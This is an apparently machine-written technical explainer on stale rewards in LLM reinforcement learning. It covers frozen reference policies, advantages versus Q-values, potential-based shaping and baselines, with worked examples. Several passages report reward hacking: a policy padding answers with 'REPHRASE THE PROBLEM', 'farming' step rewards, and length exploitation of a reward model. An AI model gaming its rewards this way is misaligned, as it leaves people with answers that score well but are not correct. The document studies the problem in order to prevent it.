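# Rewards Anchored to a Frozen Reference Policy, and How They Go Stale as Training Moves On

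## What it means to take rewards from a frozen model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving its answers numerical scores, called rewards, and updating its parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after pretraining, to make them more helpful or better at mathematics and programming. In many reinforcement learning methods for these models, the reward depends on a frozen model, which is a saved copy, usually of the model before reinforcement learning began, whose parameters no longer change. The model in training keeps changing, so a reward that was accurate for its early answers may be inaccurate for later ones. Some of these rewards stay valid anyway, but others fail for reasons different enough to need different remedies.

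### How rewards train a language model

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reduces the procedure to a three-stage loop. In generation, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a batch of prompts. In assessment, each answer receives a reward. In training, an algorithm uses the rewards to make some answers more likely and others less likely, and the loop starts again with the changed policy.

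A mathematics problem allows a very simple reward: a program compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 or 0. Where no program can check the answer, a reward model often takes over, a second language model trained on labelled answers to predict how good a new one is. To reward individual steps, developers need three further quantities, and a small problem with invented figures shows how they relate. A rectangle has a perimeter of 50 and an area of 136; how long is its longer side? (The answer is 17.)

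| Term | Meaning | In the rectangle problem |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A rule that gives each possible next step or answer a probability | Two times in three the model starts by listing whole numbers that add up to 25; otherwise it writes x(25 − x) = 136 |
| Rollout | One complete answer sampled from a policy | One full attempt, down to "the longer side is 17" |
| Reward model | A model trained on labelled answers to predict how good an answer is | It gives that attempt 0.9 |
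| Value | Expected final reward from a given point, if a stated policy carries on | The model ends at 17 in 40 attempts out of 100, so the value at the start is 0.40 |
| Q-value | Expected final reward after a particular step, if the same policy carries on | 0.50 after starting the list; 0.20 after writing the equation, because the model is poor at quadratics |
| Advantage | The Q-value minus the value | +0.10 for the list, −0.20 for the equation |

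*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) applies these definitions to mathematical reasoning and gives a reason to prefer advantages to Q-values. In its example, one step taken from a promising position lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while another taken from a poor position raises it by 0.20. Ranking by Q-value keeps the harmful step because its high score comes mostly from the position before it.

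Value, Q-value and advantage are all defined for a specific policy that continues the solution. If a different policy continues from the same half-written solution, all three change, even though the problem, the step and the answer-checker are the same.

### Where the frozen copy enters the reward

A frozen reference policy, written π0, can shape the reward in four ways. The most familiar is through a reward model fitted to labels on its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method, in which annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model r learns scores such that the probability of preferring answer y to answer y′ equals σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where x is the prompt and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An answer that scores two points higher than another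 has a predicted 88% chance of being preferred. When π0 or a closely related model generates the answers that annotators compare, it also determines which kinds of answer the reward model learns to judge.

π0 can instead supply step rewards by finishing partial answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, split solutions into steps and had a fixed model, the "completer", write eight endings from each step. Their soft label is the share of endings that reach the right answer; their hard label is 1 if any ending does. They trained a process reward model, which scores individual steps, on the hard labels, and used it to raise the accuracy of the model Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 77.9% to 84.1%. Their completer was another model, LLemma-7B, so the frozen policy here need not be the starting model. *Advantage-Guided Gate* (2026) does use the initial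 policy, and defines its target as the Q-value under π0: the average reward over m sampled endings, which approaches the true figure as m grows.

A scorer trained on completions estimates the completer's potential to reach the answer, as *SCAN* (2025) stresses, rather than whether the step is correct. These can differ because a weak completer may fail after a correct step, and a strong one may recover from a wrong step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of confusing the two. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, a scorer trained on 860,000 completion-labelled samples averaged 40.1 out of 100, while one trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples averaged 56.5.

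The log-probabilities of π0 can also enter the reward directly. Many recipes subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, which is the log of the ratio of the current policy's probability for an answer to the reference's, averaged over the current policy's answers. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines the penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word) as η times the log of that ratio. With η at 0.1, a token that has probability 0.8 under the policy and 0.2 under the reference incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln 4, about 0.14. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), as Liu and colleagues explain, the log-ratio between the trained policy and the reference, times a constant, serves as the reward, up to a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. When the frozen model serves as a teacher, the policy is rewarded for tokens to which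 the teacher gives high probability. None of these methods requires fitting a scorer, since π0 gives an exact log-probability for any text.

Finally, developers can score an answer by comparing it with a reference answer that π0 wrote for the same prompt. Fu and colleagues take the reward model's score for the new answer, r, subtract its score for the reference answer, r_ref, and use σ(r − r_ref) as the reward. By the preference formula above, this is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the new answer beats the reference answer. One reference answer per prompt was enough in their experiments. A simpler variant subtracts π0's average score.

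### Why developers freeze

The plainest reason to use a frozen model is that new labels are expensive. Zhang and colleagues started from about 500,000 problems, sampled six to eight answers to each, and ran eight completions per step. If those answers averaged ten steps, labelling every step would take 240 to 320 million completions, and few developers could repeat that after each update of the policy. *Learning Planning-based Reasoning by Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing* (2024) cites the time and expense of running such completions as a reason to fit a reusable scorer. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how to reduce the work by searching for the first wrong step by repeated halving instead of testing each step in turn. Human labels are expensive too, and Liu and colleagues review research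 on choosing which comparisons to pay for.

Frozen models also take less compute and memory than models in training, because they need no gradients or optimiser state. Engineers can therefore compress them, copy them or move them to less powerful hardware. Besta and colleagues calculate that a model in training takes up memory for four times its parameter count, not counting intermediate results.

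The other reason is stability. A fixed reward model gives the policy what Besta and colleagues call a stationary objective, so a rise in the measured reward reflects a change in the policy rather than in the reward model. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that separating reward learning from policy training has the benefit of letting developers evaluate the reward model in isolation. That evaluation is less useful if the reward model later changes. A fixed reference in the KL penalty also steadies training by discouraging the policy from moving to regions where it could exploit the reward model's flaws.

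Even so, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic algorithm for this work, does not freeze everything. Alongside the policy, it trains a critic, a model that predicts value from each point in an answer. PPO updates the critic after every batch because value depends on the current policy, whose chances of success keep changing. Standard practice therefore already assumes that value estimates must be updated during training, even though the judgement of finished answers can stay fixed.

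Setlur and colleagues nevertheless argue for deliberately measuring value under a different policy. They measure progress under a separate "prover" policy because adding the policy's own advantages to the outcome reward gives an update equivalent to using the outcome reward alone. The prover must suit the policy being trained. A prover so capable that it succeeds from any step, or so weak that it fails from every step, gives good and bad steps alike an advantage near zero. On this view, a mismatch between the two policies is acceptable in itself, but a frozen copy is a problem because the mismatch grows during training without anyone having chosen its size.

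### Three ways a frozen signal fails

Extrapolation error arises when a reward model fitted to π0's answers scores answers unlike them. If the longer solutions in the labelled data were more often right, the reward model may treat length as a sign of quality. This does little harm until the policy starts to write pages of repetition and gets high scores for it. Fu and colleagues observed a collapse of this general kind when they trained the small model Gemma2-2B with plain PPO against a frozen reward model. The measured reward kept rising, but after one pass through the data, the policy's answers to AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, were more than twice as long as the starting model's and won only 0.37% of comparisons scored by a judge model. The reward model was giving high scores to poor answers, though length may not be the only cause.

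An outdated target is a quantity that was right for π0 but is wrong for the current policy. In the rectangle problem, practice on other problems might make the policy good at quadratics, so that it now succeeds 90% of the time after writing the equation and 60% of the time after starting the list. If it still opens with the list two times in three, the value at the start is 0.70, and the advantages are now −0.10 for the list and +0.20 for the equation. The stored labels are still +0.10 and −0.20, so the reward pushes the policy away from its better method, even though the labels are accurate for π0. A human label marking the equation as correct mathematics would still be correct, so the distinction between correctness and chance of success matters for more than benchmark accuracy.

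Saturation is the loss of signal when nearly every answer from the current policy beats the fixed standard. Under the reward σ(r − r_ref), one more point of score adds 0.23 to the reward when the policy is level with the reference, but only 0.004 when it is already five points ahead. A win-or-lose reward also loses signal. If the policy wins with probability p, the standard deviation of its rewards is √(p(1 − p)), which falls from 0.5 at even odds to 0.1 when it wins 99 times in 100. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) uses this formula for problems that a policy almost always solves, where the update vanishes if all the sampled answers earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. The baseline there is the policy's own batch of attempts rather than a frozen model, but the same formula applies. A fixed set of problems can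 also saturate. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) reports 443 newly saturated prompts by step 80 of one training run.

Fu and colleagues want the reward to level off at high scores. They argue that this is where a policy is most likely to be exploiting the reward model, so levelling off removes much of the incentive to do so. However, genuine improvements beyond that point also earn almost no extra reward.

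Of these failures, only extrapolation error is an error of fit. The scorer misestimates the correct score for an unfamiliar answer, and better data can reduce the error, especially labels on answers like those the policy now writes. More data from π0 does not correct an outdated target. Completion labels are noisy, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) addresses this by treating each one as a count of successes in a few trials. If the true chance of success is one half, the standard error is about 0.18 with eight completions and under 0.02 with 800. But for the equation step in the rectangle problem, extra completions from π0 only bring the estimate closer to 0.20, when the current policy's figure is 0.90. More data doesn't fix saturation for a similar reason. A thousand more answers from π0 give a more precise estimate of its standard, but the policy still beats that standard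 as easily as before.

A single scorer can fail in several ways at once. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies critics that comment on an agent's attempts in words. Early in training, the agent makes coarse mistakes and high-level hints help. Later, its errors are subtle and hard to locate. A critic trained on the early attempts and then frozen gives advice that is partly redundant and partly misleading.

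### Stale rollouts

Engineers more often use the word "stale" for samples than for rewards. In asynchronous training, some machines generate answers while others update the policy, so the answers used in an update come from a slightly older version. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides this lag into the part that builds up before an answer is complete and the part that builds up while it waits in a pool. The reward can still be sound, since a checker that finds 17 on the last line is right whichever version of the model wrote it. The old sample appears more or less often than it would under the current policy, and importance weights, the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the sample, can correct for that. With a stale reward, even new answers from the current policy get scores that depend on π0.

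The two problems occur together when old rollouts are also used to estimate value. Suppose an older policy writes the rectangle equation and then makes a mistake solving the quadratic. The answer deserves its 0, but as evidence about the equation step, that 0 reflects the old policy's algebra. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this "advantage staleness" in *COPC*. Importance weights on the policy update correct how much a sampled step counts, but the step's advantage still depends on how the older policy continued. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *BRACE* that a critic fitted in the ordinary way to an older policy's rollouts converges to that older policy's value. They also measured the gap between old and current values, which was largest near the start of an answer, where most of the text is still to come.

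Both teams were thus dealing with a target that was outdated by a small number of updates, up to 50 in Zhao and colleagues' tests and up to 64 in Hu and colleagues'. A reference policy frozen at the start of training falls behind by the length of the whole run, unless developers occasionally replace it with a recent copy of the policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses such resets.

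## What proofs say about values estimated from the old policy

If developers knew the values of the old policy, π0, exactly, with no fitting error and no noise from a limited number of completions, any remaining problems in training would come from using the values of a policy that has since changed. Even then, some uses of π0's values stay correct however far the policy moves, while others fail after a modest improvement. Which happens depends largely on whether the training algorithm adds the values up over a whole answer or scores each step separately.

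An invented problem with two possible first steps shows the difference. The safe step leads to a correct answer 60% of the time, whatever the policy does afterwards. After the hard step, the policy has to finish the argument itself, and π0 does so correctly 30% of the time. π0 picks each first step half the time, so its value at the start is 0.45, and its advantages are +0.15 for the safe step and −0.15 for the hard one. After the hard step, its value is 0.30, so a correct finish has an advantage of +0.70 and a wrong finish −0.30. Let q be the current policy's chance of finishing correctly after the hard step. q starts at 0.30, and once training raises it above 0.60, the hard step is the better choice.

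### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the result on which most of this subject rests. Let J(π) be the expected final reward of a policy π, and let V₀, Q₀ and A₀ be the value, Q-value and advantage under π0. A state s is the problem plus everything written so far, and a is the next step. For any policy π whose answers have H steps,

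J(π) − J(π0) = E_π[A₀(s₁, a₁) + A₀(s₂, a₂) + … + A₀(s_H, a_H)],

where E_π is the average over rollouts of π. So if the new policy writes the answers and π0's advantages score the steps, the average total is exactly the new policy's improvement over π0. The two policies may differ as much as they like. (Kakade and Langford worked with discounted rewards, which adds a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount per step.)

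The proof adds up the advantages of the steps in an answer. When a step only adds text, its Q-value is the value of the state it leads to, so A₀(s_h, a_h) = V₀(s_{h+1}) − V₀(s_h). Each intermediate value then appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. After the last step, the final reward R replaces the next value, so the total for one answer is R − V₀(s₁). Averaging over the new policy's answers gives J(π) − J(π0). When a step's outcome is random, as it is after the safe step, the terms cancel on average rather than in each answer.

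The table applies several scoring rules to the example. Filler steps are lines that change nothing.

| Route | Expected outcome | Sum of advantages | First step's advantage alone | Sum of Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.60 | +0.15 | +0.15 | 0.60 |
| Safe, then two filler steps | 0.60 | +0.15 | +0.15 | 1.80 |
| Hard, then correct | 1.00 | +0.55 | −0.15 | 1.30 |
| Hard, then wrong | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.15 | 0.30 |

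The summed advantages rank the routes by their outcomes. For a policy that finishes the hard route with probability q, the expected total after choosing it is −0.15 + 0.70q − 0.30(1 − q) = q − 0.45. That exceeds the safe route's 0.15 exactly when q is above 0.60, which is the correct threshold even though the labels come from a policy that failed on the hard route 70% of the time.

Taken by itself, the first step's advantage always favours the safe step. The margin is 0.30 at the start of training, when the safe step is the better choice, and still 0.30 once the policy has learned to finish the hard route nine times in ten.

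Kakade and Langford pointed out a "measure mismatch" in the lemma. The lemma averages over states that the new policy visits, but an algorithm that is still choosing that policy has no rollouts from it. The natural substitute is the average over states that π0 visits. In the example, π0 reaches the hard branch half the time. When q is 0.9, the substitute therefore predicts a gain of 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45 for a policy that always plays safe, and −0.15 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15 for one that always takes the hard route. The true gains are the reverse, 0.15 for the safe policy and 0.45 for the hard one.

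For small changes the substitute is accurate, and Kakade and Langford worked out how small. They considered a new policy that follows the old one with probability 1 − α at each step and some candidate policy with probability α. Let 𝔸 be the candidate's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and ε the largest size its average advantage reaches at any single state. The improvement is then at least

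α/(1 − γ) × (𝔸 − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α))).

For small α, the predicted gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty grows roughly with α², so a short enough move in a direction with positive 𝔸 always improves the policy. A full move (α = 1) can make it worse. This is a strong reason to re-estimate advantages during training, so that each short move uses the current policy's advantages. If an algorithm keeps using π0's advantages and state visits, improvement is guaranteed only near π0.

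### Why a fixed potential stays valid

The same cancellation had already appeared in work on reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to help a learner that would otherwise wait a long time for any signal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered added rewards of the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state after s and the potential Φ gives each state a number. They proved that such rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged for any Φ. They also proved a converse: any other kind of addition can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless one assumes more about the environment. Several well-known failures of shaping turned out to come from added rewards that did not have this form.

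With no discount and Φ equal to V₀, the shaping reward for every step before the last is π0's advantage. The shaping theorem goes beyond the lemma because Φ need not be any policy's value function. If a scorer wrongly values the state after the hard step at 0.80 instead of 0.30, the reward is +0.35 for the hard step and only +0.20 for a correct finish, but the total is still 0.55. An outdated potential cancels out of the total in the same way.

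This holds only under two conditions. First, every finished answer must have the same potential, normally zero. Otherwise the last term stays in the sum and favours endings with high potential. Second, the reward must be the difference between two outputs of the same state scorer. If a model is trained to predict each step's advantage directly, its errors need not cancel and can add up along the answer.

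*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for several learning algorithms that store Q-values, shaping with a fixed potential Φ produces the same updates throughout training as starting the Q-values at Φ without shaping. The frozen potential therefore acts as a first guess that later experience overwrites, which helps explain why it does no lasting damage. Language models trained by policy gradients do not store Q-values in this way, so for them the equivalence is only an intuition.

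Recent papers on reasoning models apply shaping with varying strictness. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) uses γ = 1, which preserves the guarantee, and builds the potential from the probability that the reasoning has not yet gone irrecoverably wrong. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats a value-based potential as a model of what good step rewards should look like, but doesn't claim the guarantee because the true values are unavailable. *SHAPE* (2026) deliberately gives up strict invariance. It multiplies the next state's potential by a discount factor that is lower for longer segments of reasoning, so a longer segment needs a larger rise in potential to earn the same shaping reward. It proves the weaker result that correct solutions of any length still earn more than incorrect ones.

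Discounting also affects staleness, because the more heavily an algorithm discounts later advantages, the more its ranking of steps depends on how π0 would have continued. Suppose an algorithm multiplies each later advantage by λ for every step of delay, to reduce noise. In the example, the hard step then scores higher only when q exceeds 0.30 + 0.30/λ. At λ = 0.95 that threshold is 0.62, close to the true 0.60. At λ = 0.5 it is 0.90, and for λ below about 0.43 no policy is good enough for the hard step to score higher.

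### Advantages pass as step rewards and Q-values fail

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, applied these ideas to the step rewards that developers now estimate from completions. They use the advantages of any policy μ as step rewards and look for the policy π with the highest expected total. By the performance difference lemma, that total equals J(π) − J(μ) for every π. Since J(μ) is constant, the policy that maximises the total also maximises the expected true reward, J(π). This holds whether μ is the starting model, a stronger model or a very poor one. When the advantages are only approximate, they bound the loss using the approximation error and how well the data cover the states that policies might reach.

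Q-values have no such protection. Since Q₀ = A₀ + V₀, the sum of Q-values along an answer equals the sum of advantages plus the value of every state where the policy took a step. The second part rewards the policy for spending steps in promising states. In the table, two filler steps triple the safe route's total to 1.80, above the 1.30 for a correct answer by the hard route. If both routes allow filler and the limit is H steps, the safe route can collect 0.6H, while the hard route can collect 0.3(H − 1) + 1 by waiting at 0.3 until the last step, then finishing correctly. The safe route's total is still higher for every H of three or more.

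Summing Q-values can also fail without padding. Jia and colleagues built a problem in which every answer has exactly two steps. One first step allows a reward of 1 and the other at most 2/3, but the scoring policy always makes a mistake after the better one, so its Q-values for the two first steps are 0 and 1/2. Adding the Q-value of the best second step gives 0 + 1 = 1 for the better route and 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 for the worse, so a policy that maximises summed Q-values loses a third of the attainable reward. The summed advantages are 1 and 2/3, which is the correct order. The advantage of the first step alone still ranks the routes incorrectly, with 0 for the better and 1/2 for the worse, so the theorem applies only to an algorithm that uses the whole sum.

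Padding has occurred in actual training. Setlur and colleagues trained a policy on its own Q-values plus those of a separate, strong policy. The trained policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Restating a question leaves a strong policy's chance of solving it high, so the line earned a good score. The trained policy did not go on to produce correct solutions. Asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form, it restated the question, wrote down the correct formula and answered 104,005 instead of 12,650. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes the same weakness in step rewards generally, with models earning reward by writing correct but irrelevant steps.

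Another survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), still lists completion-based Q-values among the main families of step reward. Developers who train on step scores have added fixes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that policies often "farm" step rewards by repeating early steps known to earn partial credit, and subtracts 0.3 from answers that circle without reaching the result. PURE, a method described in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), replaces the sum of step scores with their minimum. When applied to π0's Q-values in the safe-or-hard problem, the minimum removes the reward for padding, since the safe route scores 0.60 with or without filler. But hard-then-correct now scores 0.30, π0's old chance of finishing, so the target is still outdated. Advantages need no fix for padding, because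 a line that changes nothing earns zero.

Policy-gradient methods commonly credit each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. When the rewards are π0's advantages, the terms cancel as before and step h receives R − V₀(s_h), the final reward minus a number that was fixed before the policy chose the step. All the information about which step was better therefore comes from R. Summed advantages stay valid because they reduce to the outcome reward. To learn more from step labels than the outcome provides, an algorithm has to use them before they cancel, and then it matters how π0 would have continued.

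### One step of policy improvement

The simplest such use is one-step policy improvement, which estimates π0's Q-values and chooses the step with the highest one in every state. The lemma guarantees that the new policy is at least as good as π0 when the values are exact. Every chosen step has an advantage of zero or more, so the expected total over a rollout of the new policy is also zero or more.

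But with π0's Q-values frozen, the improvement stops after one round, because a second round repeats the first. In the example, the new policy takes the safe step at the start, though it would finish the hard route correctly if it ever got there. Its success rate is 0.60, up from 0.45. If developers re-estimated the Q-values for this new policy, the hard step would be worth 1.00, and a second round of improvement would produce a policy that takes it and succeeds every time.

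Re-estimating values for each new policy loses nothing if the values are exact. In practice, it can make results worse, as Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) showed in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*. They trained simulated robots using only recorded data, and compared one round of improvement with repeated rounds that re-estimated Q-values for each new policy from the same recordings. A penalty kept every policy close to the one that had produced the data. On recordings from a moderately good policy for a hopping robot, one round scored 83.3 and repeated rounds scored 54.2. On recordings of random movement by a running robot, repeated rounds did better, scoring 16.3 against 6.9 for one round.

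They attribute the failures of iteration to errors in estimating values. The recorded data contain little information about what happens under a different policy, and each round exploits and amplifies the errors of the round before. They recommend one step when the original policy is already fairly good but its data cover few alternatives, and iteration when the data are large and varied. This supports freezing only when the alternative is to guess the new policy's values from old data. A developer who can sample fresh completions from the current language model has a better alternative, though sampling takes more compute.

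### Progress under a separate prover

Setlur and colleagues deliberately use the advantages of their separate prover policy, μ, one step at a time. In their update the weight on step a in state s is

Q_π(s, a) + αA_μ(s, a),

where Q_π comes from the current policy's own outcomes and α sets the strength of the bonus. Each step receives the prover's advantage for that step only. Had they credited it with all the later ones as well, the bonus would have cancelled down to the outcome reward minus a baseline, and the choice of prover would have made no difference to the average update. The method works because it gives up the invariance that Jia and colleagues proved.

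The drawback arises when the prover is a frozen π0. In the safe-or-hard problem, the safe step then has a weight of 0.60 + 0.15α and the hard step has a weight of q − 0.15α, so the update favours the hard step only when q exceeds 0.60 + 0.30α. With α at 1, as in Setlur and colleagues' toy experiment, the update favours the safe step until the policy can finish the hard route 90% of the time. Between 60% and 90%, it pushes the policy towards the worse choice. If α is above 4/3, the update never favours the hard step.

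When does a prover help? For a small update with learning rate η, the immediate gain at a state is approximately

η × (the variance of A_π + α × the average of A_π × A_μ),

with both averages taken over the steps that the policy itself would choose. The prover contributes through the product. It has to separate the policy's steps from one another, or A_μ is near zero, and it has to agree with the policy's own advantages more often than not, or the product is negative. These are the two conditions Setlur and colleagues arrive at. Their published theorem gives the prover's variance a separate, positive term, but signs in the printed proof change between lines, so the formula here comes directly from the performance difference lemma. One consequence is that a policy which almost never succeeds, and whose own advantages are all near zero, gains almost nothing at once from even the best prover.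 Any benefit comes later, if the bonus leads the policy to positions from which it sometimes succeeds and can start to learn.

The policy itself can be a suitable prover when given several attempts. If it succeeds from a state with probability Q, the best of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. If a weak policy succeeds from two steps 2% and 5% of the time, four attempts raise those chances to 7.8% and 18.5%, widening the gap from 3 points to almost 11. For steps with chances of 30% and 60%, four attempts narrow the gap from 30 points to 21, and 32 attempts nearly eliminate it. So the right prover changes as the policy improves, and one that suited the policy at the start of training can be useless later.

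In the toy experiment, a policy had to produce a hidden run of five tokens somewhere in a sequence of ten. The prover's strength was adjustable, and the policy started at 5 on the same scale. Only provers with a strength between about 8 and 15 helped. With a prover at 10, the policy reached perfect accuracy in 350 iterations, using a tenth of the samples needed with the outcome reward.

The results on language models are from 2024 and cover only small models, but they showed that step rewards could improve reinforcement learning by more than the 1 to 2% seen until then. Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on competition mathematics. With the prover's advantages as step rewards, accuracy rose by 11% and 15% over the starting policies, more than 7% better than with outcome rewards alone, and training reached the outcome-only accuracy about six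 times faster. The policies also kept more variety. When models had 64 or more attempts at each problem and needed only one success, the outcome-trained 2-billion-parameter model did worse than the same model before reinforcement learning, while the prover-trained one still did better.

Setlur and colleagues used frozen provers, which within a few gradient steps were weaker than the policies they were scoring. Training still benefited from them, and the smaller prover was the better choice for both policies. This is good evidence that an outdated prover can remain useful throughout a run of this size. According to the product formula, this is possible because the prover's advantages need only agree with the current policy's on balance. The experiments don't show how much was lost by freezing the prover, because Setlur and colleagues could not run a version that updated it, though they expected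 that version would have done better.

### A frozen baseline adds noise and no bias

If developers use a frozen value only as a baseline, it is far less delicate. A baseline is a number b that the algorithm subtracts from the reward before updating, so that it reinforces answers that do better than b and discourages answers that do worse. The average update for a prompt is

E_π[(R − b) × ∇ log π(y)],

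where y is the answer and ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make y more likely. Probabilities always sum to one, so the average of ∇ log π(y) over the policy's own answers is zero. The term with b therefore vanishes, whatever b is, provided it does not depend on the answer. The same holds at the level of steps for an offset that depends on the state and not on the step chosen, as Setlur and colleagues show for an idealised version of their update.

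A bad baseline does increase the number of samples needed. Suppose the policy now succeeds 80% of the time on a prompt, but b is still π0's success rate of 0.2. The mean square of R − b is 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.52, compared with 0.16 for a current baseline of 0.8. In general it is p(1 − p) + (p − b)², where p is the current success rate, so all the excess comes from the baseline's lag. If the size of ∇ log π(y) does not vary much with success, the stale baseline needs about three times as many answers for an equally precise update. It is still better than no baseline, which gives a mean square of 0.80. A lagging value estimate can therefore slow training without misdirecting it. But if an algorithm uses the baseline for something other than subtraction, such as discarding every answer that scores below it, a stale baseline can misdirect training too.

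### An optimal value computed from the reference policy

Any value of π0 falls behind as the policy improves. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, avoid this by estimating a different quantity from π0's answers, the value of the policy that training is supposed to end with. Their method, A*-PO, starts from the usual objective of expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from π0. For one prompt, with answers y and rewards r(y), any policy π satisfies

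E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0) = β ln E_π0[exp(r/β)] − β KL(π‖π*),

where π* gives each answer a probability proportional to π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β). The last KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the optimal policy, and its value is

V* = β ln E_π0[exp(r/β)].

This formula does not include the current policy, so developers can compute V* once from π0's answers, and it will be as correct at the end of training as at the beginning.

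In the safe-or-hard problem with β = 0.1, V* is 0.82 if each safe answer is counted as worth its average of 0.60. The optimal policy solves the problem correctly by the hard route 94% of the time, and the KL penalty lowers its value by 0.16. These results can be calculated from the answers of π0, whose own value is 0.45, because π0 already produces the correct hard solution 15% of the time and the formula only reweights π0's answers.

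Estimates of V* from π0's samples are unreliable when π0 rarely succeeds. If π0 succeeds with probability p on a problem with rewards of 0 and 1, then V* = β ln(1 − p + p e^(1/β)). For p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, V* is 0.54, almost all of it due to the 1% of answers that are correct. Eight samples from π0 contain no correct answer 92% of the time, and the estimate is then 0. If they contain one, the estimate is 0.79. Brantley and colleagues therefore assume in their proofs that π0's chance of success has a positive lower bound on every prompt. Under this assumption and some standard conditions, they prove that the method approaches the optimal policy without any special mechanism for exploration.

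A*-PO samples eight answers per prompt from π0 to estimate V*. During training it draws a single answer per prompt from the current policy and adjusts the policy to make

(β ln(π(y)/π0(y)) − (r(y) − V*))²

small. At the optimum this is zero for every answer. In the experiments the two stages used different values of β, 1/2 for estimating V* and 0.001 for training, so the number in the formula was not the optimal value for the objective in use. (For a prompt that π0 solves 1% of the time, the first setting gives 0.03 and the second 0.995.) The arithmetic of baselines suggests why this did little harm. The gradient of the squared error, taken at the policy that wrote the answer, is on average proportional to the gradient of the KL-regularised objective whatever number stands in for V*. An error there adds noise to the first update on each batch and does not bias it.

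The main benefit of the frozen estimate was shorter training time. Brantley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on competition mathematics and compared A*-PO with PPO and with GRPO, which uses the average reward of several current answers to a prompt as its baseline. For the 7-billion-parameter model, A*-PO took 11.0 hours, including the sampling from π0, and scored 76.2% on the MATH500 test. PPO took 20.5 hours and scored 74.4%, and GRPO took 20.2 hours and scored 73.2%. For the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, accuracy was about equal and A*-PO was again faster. GRPO used only two answers per prompt, fewer than is common, which made its baseline noisy. A*-PO's accuracy rose with the number of samples used to estimate V* and levelled off at about eight.

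Brantley and colleagues also tried dropping every prompt that π0 failed in all its samples. With eight samples per prompt, this cut training time by 28% and gave the best accuracy of the runs compared. The result fits their view that reinforcement learning rarely solves problems the starting model never solves. But the filter would also have a 92% chance of removing a prompt that π0 solves once in a hundred attempts, and a policy has a great deal to learn from such prompts.

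### Win rates against fixed answers

Subtracting π0's frozen score does no lasting harm because it shifts every reward for a prompt by the same amount. If the algorithm then applies a nonlinear function to the difference, as a win rate does, the frozen score no longer cancels out.

Let w be the policy's chance of beating a fixed reference answer, and s its lead over that answer on the scale of the preference model, so that w = σ(s). The slope of this curve is

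dw/ds = w(1 − w).

A small gain in quality raises the win rate by 0.25 per unit of s when the win rate is 50%, but by only 0.01 when it is 99%. The win rate still rises with quality, so worse answers do not start to score higher, as they can with an outdated advantage.

Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, as many algorithms do, does not restore the lost signal. The number of comparisons needed to detect a small improvement δ in s is proportional to the reward's variance, w(1 − w), divided by the square of the change in the expected reward, which gives 1/(w(1 − w)δ²). This is 4/δ² at even odds and 101/δ² at a win rate of 99%, about 25 times as many. Small batches can lose the signal entirely. At a 99% win rate, all eight answers in a group win 92% of the time, and an algorithm that compares the answers only with one another makes no update from those groups.

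With many prompts, the effect is partly useful. The slope is 25 times as large on a prompt where the policy wins half the time as on one where it wins 99 times in 100, so training concentrates on prompts where the policy has not yet clearly overtaken π0. This becomes a problem when the policy has overtaken π0 on nearly every prompt, because the slope is then small almost everywhere. Replacing the reference answers with recent ones brings w back towards one half and the slope back towards 0.25. It also changes what the win rate measures, since a policy that keeps improving may still win only about 50% of the time against ever newer opponents.

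## How estimation errors grow as the policy moves

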